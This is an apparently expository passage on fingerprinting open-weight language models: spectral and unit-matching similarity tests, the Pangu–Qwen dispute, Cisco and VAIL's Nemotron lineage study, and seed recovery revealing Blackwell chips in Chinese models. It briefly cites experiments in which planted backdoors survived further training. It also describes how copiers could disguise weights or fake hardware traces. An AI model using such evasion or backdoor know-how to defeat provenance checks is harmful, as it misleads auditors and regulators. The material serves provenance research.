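similarity = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−k(d − τ)))

The constant τ is the distance at which the score is 0.5, and k sets how sharply it falls around that point.

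The method relies on an earlier finding that fine-tuning mostly affects directions with small singular values. Wang, Ma and colleagues checked this on Llama-2-7B. Using the individual attention matrices, they measured an average distance of 0.0002 from the model to its fine-tuned variants and 0.0183 to unrelated models. GhostSpec scores were above 0.95 for a version of Llama-2-7B trained further on mathematics, one with 70% of its weights pruned, and an upcycled mixture-of-experts version. Wang, Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Llama model while rewarding changes to its singular values, and found it hard to change them much without hurting performance.

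Across 55 pairs, GhostSpec reached an F1 score of 0.987. F1 combines the share of derivatives that a test catches with the share of its positive results that are correct. Wang, Ma and colleagues chose the best threshold for each method using the same 55 pairs, so the score is somewhat inflated. More importantly, singular values don't show which directions a matrix stretches. Two large, independently generated random matrices of the same shape have almost the same singular values. Training changes this pattern, but it may well do so in similar ways for models with similar designs and training recipes.

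### Matching units before comparing them

AWM keeps the directions. It first estimates how a copier might have rearranged the hidden state, then compares the attention matrices with a measure that ignores rotation.

Each model's embedding table has a row for every token and a column for every position in the hidden state. Zeng, Chen and colleagues keep only the tokens that both models share, and compute the cosine similarity C between every column of one table and every column of the other. If model B descends from model A, each column of A should have one clear counterpart in B, even if the copier reordered the columns. A strongly negative similarity indicates that the copier flipped the column's sign.

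They then pair every column of A with exactly one column of B, choosing the pairing π that makes the total similarity as large as possible:

maximise Σₖ |C(k, π(k))|

This is a linear assignment problem, like giving each worker one job so that total output is highest. Suppose A has two columns. The first has similarities of 0.1 and −0.9 with the two columns it could be paired with, and the second has similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 with the same two. Keeping the order gives 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Swapping the columns and flipping the sign of the −0.9 gives 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7, so the method does both. For thousands of columns, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every possible one.

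After rearranging A's Q and K matrices accordingly, Zeng, Chen and colleagues compare each with its counterpart in B by centered kernel alignment, or CKA. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the linear form:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are the two matrices after subtracting each column's mean, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The formula is equivalent to a cosine similarity between two tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, each containing the dot products between every pair of rows in one matrix. Rotating all the rows together doesn't change their dot products, as in the earlier example of (3, 4) and (2, 1). *AttnDiff* (2026), which uses CKA in a different fingerprint, contains a proof that CKA doesn't change when the columns are permuted, rotated, or all multiplied by the same positive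 constant. The rows of X and Y must still correspond, and the assignment step matches them.

AWM uses a version of CKA that corrects a bias in the ordinary estimate. Its final score is the average absolute CKA value over the Q and K matrices of all layers. The whole calculation takes under 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues tested AWM on 60 pairs of a base model and its derivative and 90 pairs of independent models. The derivatives covered six kinds of alteration: supervised fine-tuning, continued pre-training on up to 5.5 trillion tokens, reinforcement learning, extension to images or other media, pruning, and upcycling. AWM identified every derivative without a false positive. The AUC is the probability that a method scores a random related pair higher than a random unrelated one. It was 1.000 for AWM, 0.957 for HuRef and 0.778 for REEF, which compares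 internal representations.

Ninety unrelated pairs cannot establish a very low false-positive rate. A test that wrongly flagged 3% of unrelated pairs would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the 90. The assignment step is also limited to searching for permutations and sign flips, so a copier who folded away the normalization weights and then rotated the whole hidden state would probably defeat it. There is no sign that anyone has disguised a released model this thoroughly.

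### Exact p-values from shuffled models

The similarity scores discussed so far all need a threshold calibrated on other models. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by testing the hypothesis that two models started from independent random weights.

The units inside a feed-forward block have no natural order. Their weights start as random numbers, so every order is equally likely before training, and the usual training algorithms treat every unit alike. Shuffling the units before training would produce the same finished model with its units shuffled. A shuffled copy of a finished model is therefore exactly as likely an outcome of training as the model itself, and creating one takes almost no computation.

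To test models A and B, Zhu and colleagues make T shuffled copies of A and measure how similar each copy is to B. If B has nothing to do with A, then A's real order should resemble B's no more than a shuffled order does, and its rank among the T + 1 versions is a matter of luck. The p-value then comes from the same kind of counting as in the first section:

p = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar to B as A is) / (T + 1)

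With 99 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. The shuffled copies replace the unrelated models used in a normal calibration, but they have the same architecture and training data as A, so there is no dispute about whether the comparison is fair.

The p-value is exact if the random starting weights favour no particular ordering of the units and the training algorithm treats all units alike. A developer who set each unit's learning rate according to its position would break the second condition. Only A has to meet these conditions, so a company can use its own model as A and test a suspect model without trusting the suspect's developer. If a copier has shuffled the suspect's units, the test will probably miss the connection, but it won't produce a false accusation.

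Getting very small p-values this way would take a very large number of copies. Zhu and colleagues therefore also use a shortcut. They match the units of A and B by linear assignment and test whether the matching preserves the units' order. For independent models, every matching is equally likely, so the p-value follows from a standard formula for rank correlation. They then combine the p-values from the L layers by Fisher's method, which compares −2 Σ ln p with a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom.

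Zhu and colleagues applied the tests to 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture (210 pairs). All 69 related pairs had very low p-values. With the shortcut, these p-values were too small for the computer to represent (below about 10⁻³⁰⁸), even for a model that had trained on 750 billion further tokens. The test also linked Miqu-70B, the Mistral model that leaked in January 2024, to Meta's Llama 2-70B. Zhu and colleagues also trained two models as a hard negative control, using the same architecture and data but different random starting weights and data order. The p-values showed no sign of a relationship at any of four checkpoints.

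A variant of the test is meant for suspect models that someone may have disguised. It matches the units twice, using two different sets of weights that any harmless reordering must rearrange in the same way, and tests whether the two matchings agree. This variant has no mathematical guarantee, but its results for 141 independent pairs were spread about evenly between 0 and 1, as real p-values would be.

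Zhang and Goldstein calculate p-values from the embedding tables instead. They find the rotation that best aligns one model's table with the other's, and then measure how close this rotation is to a pure reordering. Their measure, c, equals the size of the hidden state, n, for a perfect match. Unrelated models should produce a random rotation, for which a high c is extremely unlikely:

p ≤ n! × e^(−c²/2)

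The factor n!, the number of possible orders, corrects for having picked the best one.

One experiment gave Qwen2.5-0.5B (n = 896) a new tokenizer and a blank embedding table, then continued training. After 1.64 billion tokens, c was 94.5, which is not significant because n! still outweighs the exponential. After 12 billion tokens, the new embeddings had aligned with the old layers, and c was 325.9, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶. For Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and the dense model from which Alibaba upcycled it, the p-value was about 10⁻³⁶¹⁰⁴⁹. Such p-values can't be taken literally, since a software bug or a wrong assumption is vastly more likely, but they rule out coincidence.

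A low p-value in either test shows that two models share some of their starting weights or later ones. Like a similarity score, it does not show which model descends from the other, or whether both descend from a third. Two developers who used the same design and, by coincidence, the same random seed would also get a low p-value. The tests would classify a distilled student model as independent of its teacher.

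### Later tests of Pangu

Wang, Ma and colleagues applied GhostSpec to the dispute. Pangu scored 0.93 with Qwen2.5-14B, 0.95 with OpenMath-Nemotron-14B (a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B), 0.35 with Yi-1.5-9B and 0.00 with Llama-2-13B. They conclude that a connection to the Qwen2.5-14B family is possible but that "further evidence is needed for confirmation".

This adds to HonestAGI's finding because the two methods measure different properties. HonestAGI compared how the size of the attention weights varies from layer to layer. GhostSpec rescales the singular values within each layer, which removes differences in overall size between layers, and then compares the shape of the rescaled values.

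However, Llama-2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B scored 0.78 in the same comparisons, although they come from different developers and have no known connection. The two have matching attention layouts, as Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B do. A true derivative, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, scored only 0.87 with its parent. Pangu's 0.93 is higher than both figures, which fits HonestAGI's theory, but the gap between related and unrelated models is narrow when the designs match. It is also a little odd that Pangu is closer to Qwen2.5-14B than the Coder model is, if Huawei had rebuilt the feed-forward blocks and trained for 13 trillion more tokens. Alibaba used 5.5 trillion for the Coder model, though much of that was code, which may have changed the weights more.

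Zhang and Goldstein chart p-values for every pair among 25 models, including Pangu. They list Pangu under "models of unclear origin" and draw no conclusion about it in their discussion.

No published test has settled whether Pangu descends from Qwen2.5-14B. There is good evidence that the two models are similar, and descent is a plausible explanation, but a shared design and a similar training recipe could account for at least part of the resemblance. A test that matches individual units should be able to distinguish these explanations, because a given unit is unlikely to play the same role in two separately trained models. With a hidden state of 5,120, Zhang and Goldstein's formula would give a significant result once c passed about 280, or 5% of its maximum. Both sets of weights are public, so anyone could run the calculation. A clear match would be very hard for Huawei to explain. Finding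 no match would be weaker evidence, because Pangu's long training could have erased one, but Huawei could strengthen that evidence by releasing early checkpoints.

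## Tracing Qwen ancestry in NVIDIA's Nemotron models

NVIDIA documents where the weights of its Nemotron models came from, so researchers can use these models to check how well a fingerprinting test works. They can't do this with Pangu, because nobody outside Huawei can say for certain whether it descends from Qwen. Some Nemotron models started from Alibaba's Qwen checkpoints, some from Meta's Llama, and some from weights that NVIDIA trained itself. In *Models don’t have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen is still detectable in models that NVIDIA trained further and released under its own name. The August study is joint work by the networking and security company Cisco and the fingerprinting company VAIL, which each supplied one method.

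Some Nemotron models descend from Qwen through another company's model. NVIDIA made AceReason-Nemotron-7B by further training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek had made from a Qwen model.

### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

Cisco's instrument is an open-source program that needs white-box access. As Cisco describes it, the program first compares the two models' configuration files, which list their architectures. If the architectures match, it reports that the models are related without opening the weights. Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* documentation calls this result a "Confirmed Match", which is too strong. This first stage would presumably link even the two separately trained models in Zhu and colleagues' hard negative control. Chang and colleagues left it out of their analysis and used only the second stage, which computes five signals from the weights:

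- Embedding anchor similarity: the program selects a set of tokens, computes the cosine similarity between every pair of their embeddings, and correlates the resulting table with the other model's table.
- Embedding norm distribution: it measures the length of every token's embedding, sorts the lengths into a histogram, and compares the histograms by cosine similarity.
- Norm layer fingerprint: it joins all the normalization weights into one list and compares the lists by cosine similarity.
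- Layer energy profile: it takes the square root of the sum of squared weights in each layer, and computes the Pearson correlation between the two models' curves.
- Weight vector correlation: it compares a statistical summary of each layer with its counterpart and averages the cosine similarities.

The norm layer fingerprint is the measure that misled Ko in the Solar dispute, and the layer energy profile closely resembles HonestAGI's curves. Neither would be convincing alone. The program combines all five signals into a weighted average called the identity score. It gives more weight to signals that separated related from unrelated pairs well in Cisco's tests. If it cannot compute a signal, for example because the models have different numbers of layers, it drops that signal and scales up the weights of the others. It ignores tokenizers because separately trained models often share one.

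Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs, using a threshold of 0.70. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* reports that the kit was 96.4% accurate, that 98.1% of its positive results were correct, and that it found 94.6% of the related pairs. These percentages imply that it missed three related pairs and wrongly flagged one unrelated pair, a false-positive rate of 1.8% (1/56). The kit recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or quantized derivative, and it correctly classified OpenLLaMA, an independent reproduction, as unrelated to Llama 2.

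Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes. One involved a 12-layer model distilled into one with four layers and half the width. Another involved a model whose vocabulary was rebuilt before further training on a specialised subject. Such changes leave few corresponding layers, positions or tokens in the two models. This explanation fits the missed pairs, but it is hard to see how it could account for the false match. The distilled model may also have inherited no weights, and it counts as a miss only because Cisco's definition of lineage includes distillation.

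The results are probably somewhat optimistic as well. According to the documentation, Cisco weighted the five signals using a 111-pair benchmark, apparently the same one it used to measure accuracy.

### VAIL's fingerprint

VAIL's method fingerprints a model from its outputs, without using its weights. It feeds fixed tokens through the model and records the logits, the scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. From these it derives a matrix that serves as a linear approximation of the model. The fingerprint is a list of the sizes of that matrix's eigenvalues.

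An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged. A matrix that turns (x, y) into (3x, y/2) has eigenvalues 3 and 0.5, because it triples vectors along the first axis and halves those along the second. VAIL compares two models' lists of eigenvalues and gives a similarity score between 0 and 1. Chang and colleagues give no formula for the approximation or the score, so an outsider could not repeat this half of the study from the paper alone.

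Because the fingerprint comes entirely from the model's output, reordering or rotating the weights in ways that leave the output unchanged would not affect it. But it requires the logits, which most commercial services don't return in full. An investigator would normally have to run the model or get help from whoever does. (VAIL also has a tool that works from sampled replies. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe it as a monitor for changes in an online service, and it reacts even to quantization, so it is not a test of ancestry.)

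### Counting Qwen neighbours

Chang and colleagues did not report how similar each Nemotron was to its documented parent. Instead, they ranked all the other models in a catalogue by their similarity to it and counted how many of the closest ones, its neighbourhood, were Qwen models. They then averaged over the Nemotrons and compared the result with Qwen's share of the whole catalogue:

enrichment = average Qwen share of neighbourhoods / Qwen share of catalogue

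Enrichment is Qwen's share of the models nearest a Nemotron divided by its share of the whole catalogue, so a value of 1 means that Qwen models are no more common near Nemotrons than elsewhere. VAIL's catalogue contains 1,159 models, of which 14.9% are Qwen, and the neighbourhood is the closest 100. The Qwen-based Nemotrons had an average of 28.1 Qwen models in their neighbourhoods, an enrichment of 1.89. Cisco's catalogue contains 184 models, of which 12.0% are Qwen, and the neighbourhood is the closest 15. Qwen's share of the neighbourhood was 20.9%, an enrichment of 1.74.

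| Nemotron models | VAIL: number | VAIL: Qwen share | VAIL: enrichment | Cisco: number | Cisco: Qwen share | Cisco: enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-based | 27 | 28.1% | 1.89 | 22 | 20.9% | 1.74 |
| NVIDIA-native | 10 | 20.4% | 1.37 | 9 | 11.9% | 0.99 |
| Llama-based | 9 | 3.9% | 0.26 | 6 | 0.0% | 0.00 |
| All | 46 | 21.7% | 1.46 | 37 | 15.3% | 1.27 |

A share of 20.9% is only about three models in 15, even though these Nemotrons are known descendants of Qwen. The share may be low because Cisco's catalogue has only about 22 Qwen models, of various sizes, so a given Nemotron may have few close relatives among them. Other Qwen-based Nemotrons in the neighbourhood also probably count as NVIDIA models rather than Qwen models. Enrichment may therefore understate how well the underlying similarity scores identify relatives.

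It is also unreliable for individual models. At least one Qwen-based Nemotron had no Qwen models among its 100 closest neighbours in VAIL's catalogue, while another had 54. In Cisco's catalogue, the Qwen share ranged from 7% to 33% for both the Qwen-based and the NVIDIA-native models.

Chang and colleagues used the Jonckheere–Terpstra statistic to test whether the three groups differ in the expected order. It counts how often, in pairs of models from different groups, the model from the group with the higher predicted share actually has the higher share. With Cisco's kit, this was true of 347 out of 384 pairs. None of 100,000 shuffles of the shares among the models reached that count, which gives a p-value of 0.00001. With VAIL's fingerprint, it was true of 480 out of 603 pairs, with a p-value of 0.00002.

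The Llama-based models account for much of this. In Cisco's results, none of them had a Qwen neighbour and every other Nemotron had at least one, so all 186 pairs with a Llama-based model came out as predicted. Of the 198 pairs that compared a Qwen-based model with an NVIDIA-native one, 161 (81%) came out as predicted, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. The kit can therefore tell these two groups apart, but less cleanly than the tiny p-value suggests.

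For all 37 Nemotrons together, Cisco's 95% confidence interval for enrichment is 0.99 to 1.56. Chang and colleagues obtained it by repeatedly drawing 37 models at random from the 37, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the result. The interval includes 1, so by this measure it is uncertain whether Nemotrons as a whole resemble Qwen more than chance would predict. The combined figure isn't very informative anyway, because it depends on how many Nemotrons of each kind are in the catalogue. For the Qwen-based models alone, the interval is 1.46 to 2.02 with Cisco's kit and 1.53 to 2.24 with VAIL's fingerprint.

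Even these intervals are probably too narrow. They treat each model as a separate piece of evidence, but 16 of the 27 Qwen-based models in VAIL's catalogue belong to just three series (OpenCodeReasoning, OpenMath and OpenReasoning).

### Other explanations for the resemblance

The controls were Google's and Meta's models, which have no documented Qwen ancestry. With VAIL's fingerprint, Qwen's enrichment was 1.00 around Google's models and 0.15 around Meta's. With Cisco's kit, it was 0.81 around Google's and 0.30 around Meta's. Qwen's abundance in the catalogues therefore does not explain the result for Nemotron.

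Shared architecture might explain part of the resemblance, because a Qwen-based Nemotron normally keeps Qwen's architecture, while Google's and Meta's models have their own. As in the Pangu dispute, independent models with Qwen's architecture would have been a stricter control. However, NVIDIA's own training methods are unlikely to have caused the resemblance, because the Llama-based Nemotrons come from the same company and have very few Qwen neighbours.

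The two methods disagree most about the NVIDIA-native models. Cisco's kit puts them almost exactly at the base rate, as one would expect of models with no Qwen weights, whereas VAIL's fingerprint puts them above it. NVIDIA says it has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could make a model behave more like Qwen without passing on any weights. With only ten models and two different catalogues, Chang and colleagues could not rule out chance or differences between the catalogues. (Resemblance caused by distillation comes up again in the 2026 accusations.)

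Cisco's blog post on the study says that a model's publisher and country do not reliably predict its technical lineage. NVIDIA's documentation had already established that. The fingerprints add the narrower finding that traces of a Qwen parent remain measurable, at least across a group of models, after another company's training.

### When similarity counts as lineage

The study uses Cisco's Model Provenance Constitution, a set of definitions under which two models are linked only if a causal chain connects their weights. The chain may consist of further training, distillation, mechanical changes such as quantization or merging, exact copying, or several of these in sequence. Including distillation makes the definition broad, but the study counts only "formal distillation" as a link, not training on another model's synthetic data alone.

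Shared architecture, tokenizers, training data and objectives do not count, and neither does a shared random seed.

Under the evidence rule, a similarity score alone never establishes lineage. Cisco accepts three kinds of evidence:

1. Official documentation in which the developer names the parent and the method.
2. Verification of the checkpoints, by matching hashes, comparing layers or repeating the derivation.
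3. An authoritative analysis by a third party, which must be peer-reviewed or widely cited.

The rule labels two models independent when there is doubt. Cisco's reason is that a false match can lead directly to a licensing accusation or a security alert, while other checks may still catch a missed match. But "independent" may then mean only that nobody has proved a connection. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B would get this label, as would any copy whose maker didn't disclose its origin and disguised the weights well enough.

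The boundary between inadmissible similarity and admissible verification isn't entirely clear either. A layer-by-layer comparison is itself a measure of similarity. Tests that match individual units and give a p-value seem to fall somewhere in between, and they are much stronger evidence than a neighbourhood count. (What a court would accept is a separate matter.)

### Rules based on a publisher's country

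Lineage is only one of the facts that a country label may be meant to capture. Chang and colleagues distinguish six:

1. Organisational attribution: who developed, released or licensed the model. For AceReason-Nemotron-7B, the publisher is NVIDIA.
2. Weight provenance: which checkpoints the weights came from. Here they lead back through DeepSeek to Alibaba.
3. Data provenance: where the training data came from and how people processed it.
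4. Model-mediated training influence: which other models wrote training data, graded answers or supplied rewards. DeepSeek's R1 model wrote the examples on which DeepSeek trained the Qwen model.
5. Operational control: who hosts the model, updates it or can switch it off. If a company downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines, this is mostly the company itself.
6. Behavioural characteristics: measurable similarities, which can be evidence for some of the other facts.

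In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), a press release from the congressional Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. A ban like this needs to specify whether it covers AceReason-Nemotron-7B, an American model with DeepSeek and Alibaba models among its ancestors.

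Whether a rule should go by the publisher's country depends on what the rule is for. If the concern is that a foreign company could read users' data or cut off a service, it matters who hosts the model and who controls its updates. A Chinese model running on an American company's own computers, with no connection to the model's developer, may pose little risk of this kind. If the concern is a hidden flaw in the weights, the publisher's country is a poor guide, because a flaw could pass from a Chinese checkpoint to an American derivative. Chang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which planted backdoors survived further training. They did not test whether any Nemotron inherited a flaw from Qwen, and lineage alone would not show that it had. For sanctions or a preference for domestic suppliers, the publisher's country may be the right criterion.

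Cisco has a commercial interest in this argument, since companies have more reason to buy provenance checks if country labels are inadequate. Cisco's *AI supply chain security, AI lifecycle security* advertises a product that checks models' provenance before they enter a customer's systems, and warns that traditional tools fail to address geopolitical risks. However, the study doesn't recommend any particular restriction, and anyone can download Cisco's kit and try to reproduce Cisco's half of the results.

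The coding model Composer 2 is an example of the problem outside NVIDIA. Anysphere, the American company that makes the coding tool Cursor, launched it in March 2026 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, a model by China's Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers further pre-trained Kimi K2.5, mostly on code, and then applied reinforcement learning.

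Composer 2 is therefore certainly descended from a Kimi model, but there is no sign that Anysphere broke a rule. Dataconomy quotes Moonshot's Kimi account as saying that Cursor used the model through an authorised commercial partnership. It also quotes Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger, who called the omission "a miss". Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 went into the base model. That figure measures how much training Cursor added, not how much the weights changed.

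A joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the China committee found in November that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use was hard to track. Its main examples included Anysphere, Airbnb and DoorDash. All three companies briefed the lawmakers on how they had built Chinese models into their products, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

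## Traces of restricted chips in Chinese model weights

Published weights can also contain evidence about the computers that produced them. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (12 November 2026), the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue reported signs of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in six models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. Exporting Blackwell chips to China requires a US licence, and there are no reports that anyone has obtained one. Earlier models from the same four companies had signs of Hopper, an older generation of NVIDIA chips.

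DePue needed only the weights that the companies had released. Others had already accused two of these companies, without publishing technical evidence. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that smugglers dismantled Blackwell chips in foreign data centres and shipped them to China for DeepSeek. In the summer of 2026, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s, a Blackwell model, and had used others in Thailand.

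### How the number of processors affects the weights

Before training, software fills a model's tables with pseudo-random numbers. These look random, but a generator computes them all from a starting value called the seed, so the same seed and settings always give the same numbers. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, says the generator is Philox, part of the training software PyTorch.

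A GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computation, divides this job among many parallel threads. Each thread has its own list of numbers and writes them into the table at regular intervals. Suppose there are three threads, A, B and C, and A1 is the first number on A's list. The table begins:

A1, B1, C1, A2, B2, C2

With a fourth thread, D, the same seed gives:

A1, B1, C1, D1, A2, B2

Only the first three positions match. An investigator who knows the seed can therefore work out how many threads filled the table.

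NVIDIA's chips group their threads into processors called streaming multiprocessors. When PyTorch fills a large table, it uses 2,048 threads on each processor, so the number of threads reveals the number of processors. (A small table may not need all the threads, in which case it can come out the same on different chips.)

| Processors | Threads | Chips | Models with this reading |
|---|---|---|---|
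| 132 | 270,336 | Hopper: H800, H100 SXM, H200 | DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax-M2.7, Ling-3.0-flash |
| 148 | 303,104 | Blackwell: B200, B300 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniMax-M3 |
| 152 | 311,296 | Blackwell: GB200, GB300 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1-Pro, Ling-3.1-flash |

Chips in the same row have the same number of processors, so the method cannot tell them apart.

### Recovering the seed

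Training changes some weights much more than others. A vocabulary may include tokens that never occur in the training data, so their embeddings can stay almost exactly at their initial values. Most other weights change much more, but according to Owen they keep a weak, measurable relationship to their initial values.

DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout and, for each model, selected the one that best reproduced the surviving pattern. DePue then tested that combination, without adjusting it, on weights left out of the search.

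Even a faint relationship can be enough, because a model has so many weights. Suppose that the starting values have a standard deviation of s₀, and that training adds changes with a standard deviation of s₁ that have nothing to do with them. The correlation between starting and finished weights is then

r = s₀ / √(s₀² + s₁²)

If the changes are typically 20 times as large as the starting values, the correlation r is only about 0.05. But with a wrong seed or layout, the correlation across a million weights would typically be about 1/√1,000,000, or 0.001, positive or negative, so the right combination would give a correlation about 50 times as large.

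### Six trillion chances to be wrong

Statisticians express that factor in sigma. One sigma is the standard deviation of the results expected from chance alone, so for a correlation r across n independent weights, the number of sigmas is about r√n. The example above gives 50 sigma. Unemployment Labs' strongest evidence for each of the six models ranges from 49 to 1,385 sigma. By this formula, even a perfect correlation would need about 1.9 million weights to reach 1,385 sigma.

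These figures need to be high because the search was so large. In a single test, chance produces a result above 5 sigma about once in 3.5 million attempts, which would normally be very convincing. In 6 trillion attempts, it would do so about 1.7 million times. For N independent attempts, the highest chance result is roughly

√(2 ln N)

which is 7.7 when N is 6 trillion. This agrees with the report's figure of about 8 sigma. A best match of 8 sigma would therefore mean nothing, while 49 is far out of reach.

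Multiplying a p-value by the number of attempts applies the same correction. The weakest individual test in the report reaches 20 sigma, a p-value of about 10⁻⁸⁹, and multiplying that by 6 trillion still gives about 10⁻⁷⁶. A test on weights left out of the search doesn't need the correction, because only one combination remains to be tested.

Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation for these matches. But a bug or a wrong assumption about how a chip lays out its numbers could still produce a wrong reading, however statistically significant the match, so it is important to check the method against known hardware.

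### Tests on known hardware

The method's results matched the developers' public statements about their hardware for all 24 models that had such statements. This is a good result, but a method that was wrong 10% of the time would still have about an 8% chance of getting all 24 right. The result also depends on how varied the models are, since a method that always returned "Hopper" would do well on a list of Hopper models. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra is a useful check because NVIDIA's technical report lists the GB200 for one phase of its training, and DePue's method gave the expected reading of 152.

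The tests on physical chips are more convincing. *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article about the investigation, reports that DePue ran standard PyTorch on a B300 and compared the output with 469 rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The correlation was above 0.99 for 461 rows, and 445 matched bit for bit. An H100 could not reproduce them. For Kimi K3, only 13 rows had survived well enough to compare, and a GB200 reproduced all 13. A bit-for-bit match of hundreds of rows is almost as conclusive as a matching hash, and it confirms that DePue had found the right seed and layout for V4-Flash.

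The report identifies one other chip that could have produced the same layouts, AMD's MI300X. A developer can configure it to use only 148 or 152 of its processing units, and DePue confirmed that it then distributes the numbers in the same way. However, AMD and NVIDIA chips differ slightly in how they perform one calculation. In V4-Flash, DePue found 377 values for which the two manufacturers' chips give different results. The published weights matched NVIDIA's result in 363 cases, AMD's in none, and neither in 14.

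This comparison could not identify the chip manufacturer for the other five models. Unemployment Labs considers AMD very unlikely for them, because a company would have had to set up a whole cluster in this unusual way. The MI300X is also restricted from export to China, so even if the report were wrong about the manufacturer, it would still have found signs of a restricted chip.

Outsiders can check part of this work. Jones (2026) notes in *DeepSeek Blackwell Claim* that DePue published scripts and selected rows for five models, including the older DeepSeek-V3, but that releasing code is not independent replication. According to Antipov, nobody had independently confirmed all the findings as of 16 November.

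### Seeds as evidence of lineage

Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3. Unemployment Labs suggests that K3.1-Pro may be a checkpoint of K3 with further post-training (the fine-tuning that follows a model's main training). If so, the two models are not independent evidence about Moonshot's chips, and the six models come from only five training runs.

A shared seed does not by itself prove that one model descends from another. Developers often pick a simple number, and the example in PyTorch's *Reproducibility* documentation uses 0. If Moonshot had separately trained two models of the same design with the same seed, both would have started from identical weights without either descending from the other.

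The recovered seed could help distinguish the two cases. It gives the starting weights, so an investigator could measure how far K3 and K3.1-Pro each moved from them and how far apart the two finished models are. If K3.1-Pro is a fine-tuned version of K3, the finished models should be much closer to each other than either is to the starting weights.

*SeedPrints* (2025) describes a way to detect whether models started from the same random weights, without recovering the seed. An untrained model already favours some tokens over others, purely because of its random weights. In experiments on Llama-style and Qwen-style models, these weak preferences remained detectable throughout training. The method could distinguish models with different seeds, so it is stricter than a test that only recognises a shared architecture.

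*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) explains how to compare two trained models when their untrained versions are unavailable. The investigator feeds n inputs to each model and averages the outputs:

ḡ = (1/n) Σ g(xᵢ)

Here g(xᵢ) is the model's list of scores for all tokens, or its last hidden state. The highest entries of ḡ are the model's preferences. A statistical test then compares whole distributions of values, because a summary such as the mean can be unstable when the distributions overlap a lot. Unlike DePue's search, this method gives no information about the hardware.

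Random seeds can also affect a model's writing. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Suzuki, Ri and Takase, 2025) found that models trained on identical data could produce distinguishable text even when only their seeds differed.

A derivative model inherits its ancestor's starting values, so its hardware reading may describe the chips used for the ancestor. Composer 2, which Anysphere built on Kimi K2.5, would presumably give the same Hopper reading as K2.5, whatever chips Anysphere used. Quantization should weaken the trace only slightly, though it would prevent bit-for-bit matches. Distillation alone would not pass on the trace.

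Different parts of one model can also match different chips. Moonshot posted Kimi K2.7-Code six weeks before K3. Most of the model comes from the company's Hopper-era weights, but a small part matches the B200 or B300, so Moonshot may have added that part later on newer chips.

### Starting a model without leaving a trace

The method works only if developers generate the starting weights with a routine whose output varies with the chip. A developer could instead generate them on a CPU, a computer's general-purpose processor, and copy them to the GPUs. The numbers would still depend on the seed, but their order would no longer reveal how many processors the GPUs had. Filling the tables in small pieces might have the same effect.

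A missing trace is therefore hard to interpret. DePue found no NVIDIA fingerprint in LongCat-2.0, which the Chinese company Meituan says it trained entirely on specialised AI chips. The result fits Meituan's account, but a model initialized on a CPU and then trained on NVIDIA chips could also lack the fingerprint.

A developer could also create a false trace by calculating what different layouts would produce, as DePue's search did, and giving a Blackwell model the starting weights of a Hopper one. Reordering the hidden state after training, as described in the Pangu section, would disguise the weights by moving the surviving values out of their original positions. The search would then fail unless the investigator first reversed the change.

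There is no sign that DeepSeek did this with V4. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* describes a February 2026 Reuters report in which a US official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of American chips before releasing its next model. If DeepSeek tried to remove them, it missed this one. Now that the method is public, companies that want to hide their use of restricted chips can easily avoid leaving the trace in future models.

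### From a chip reading to a breach of export rules

The reading shows which chip created the starting weights, which may not have come from the machines that did the training. Press coverage often missed this distinction. For example, the Tom's Hardware headline *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using…* refers to training rather than initialization. The report is also inconsistent. Its summary says the fingerprint supports the inference about training but doesn't prove it, while its list of findings calls the six models "Blackwell-trained".

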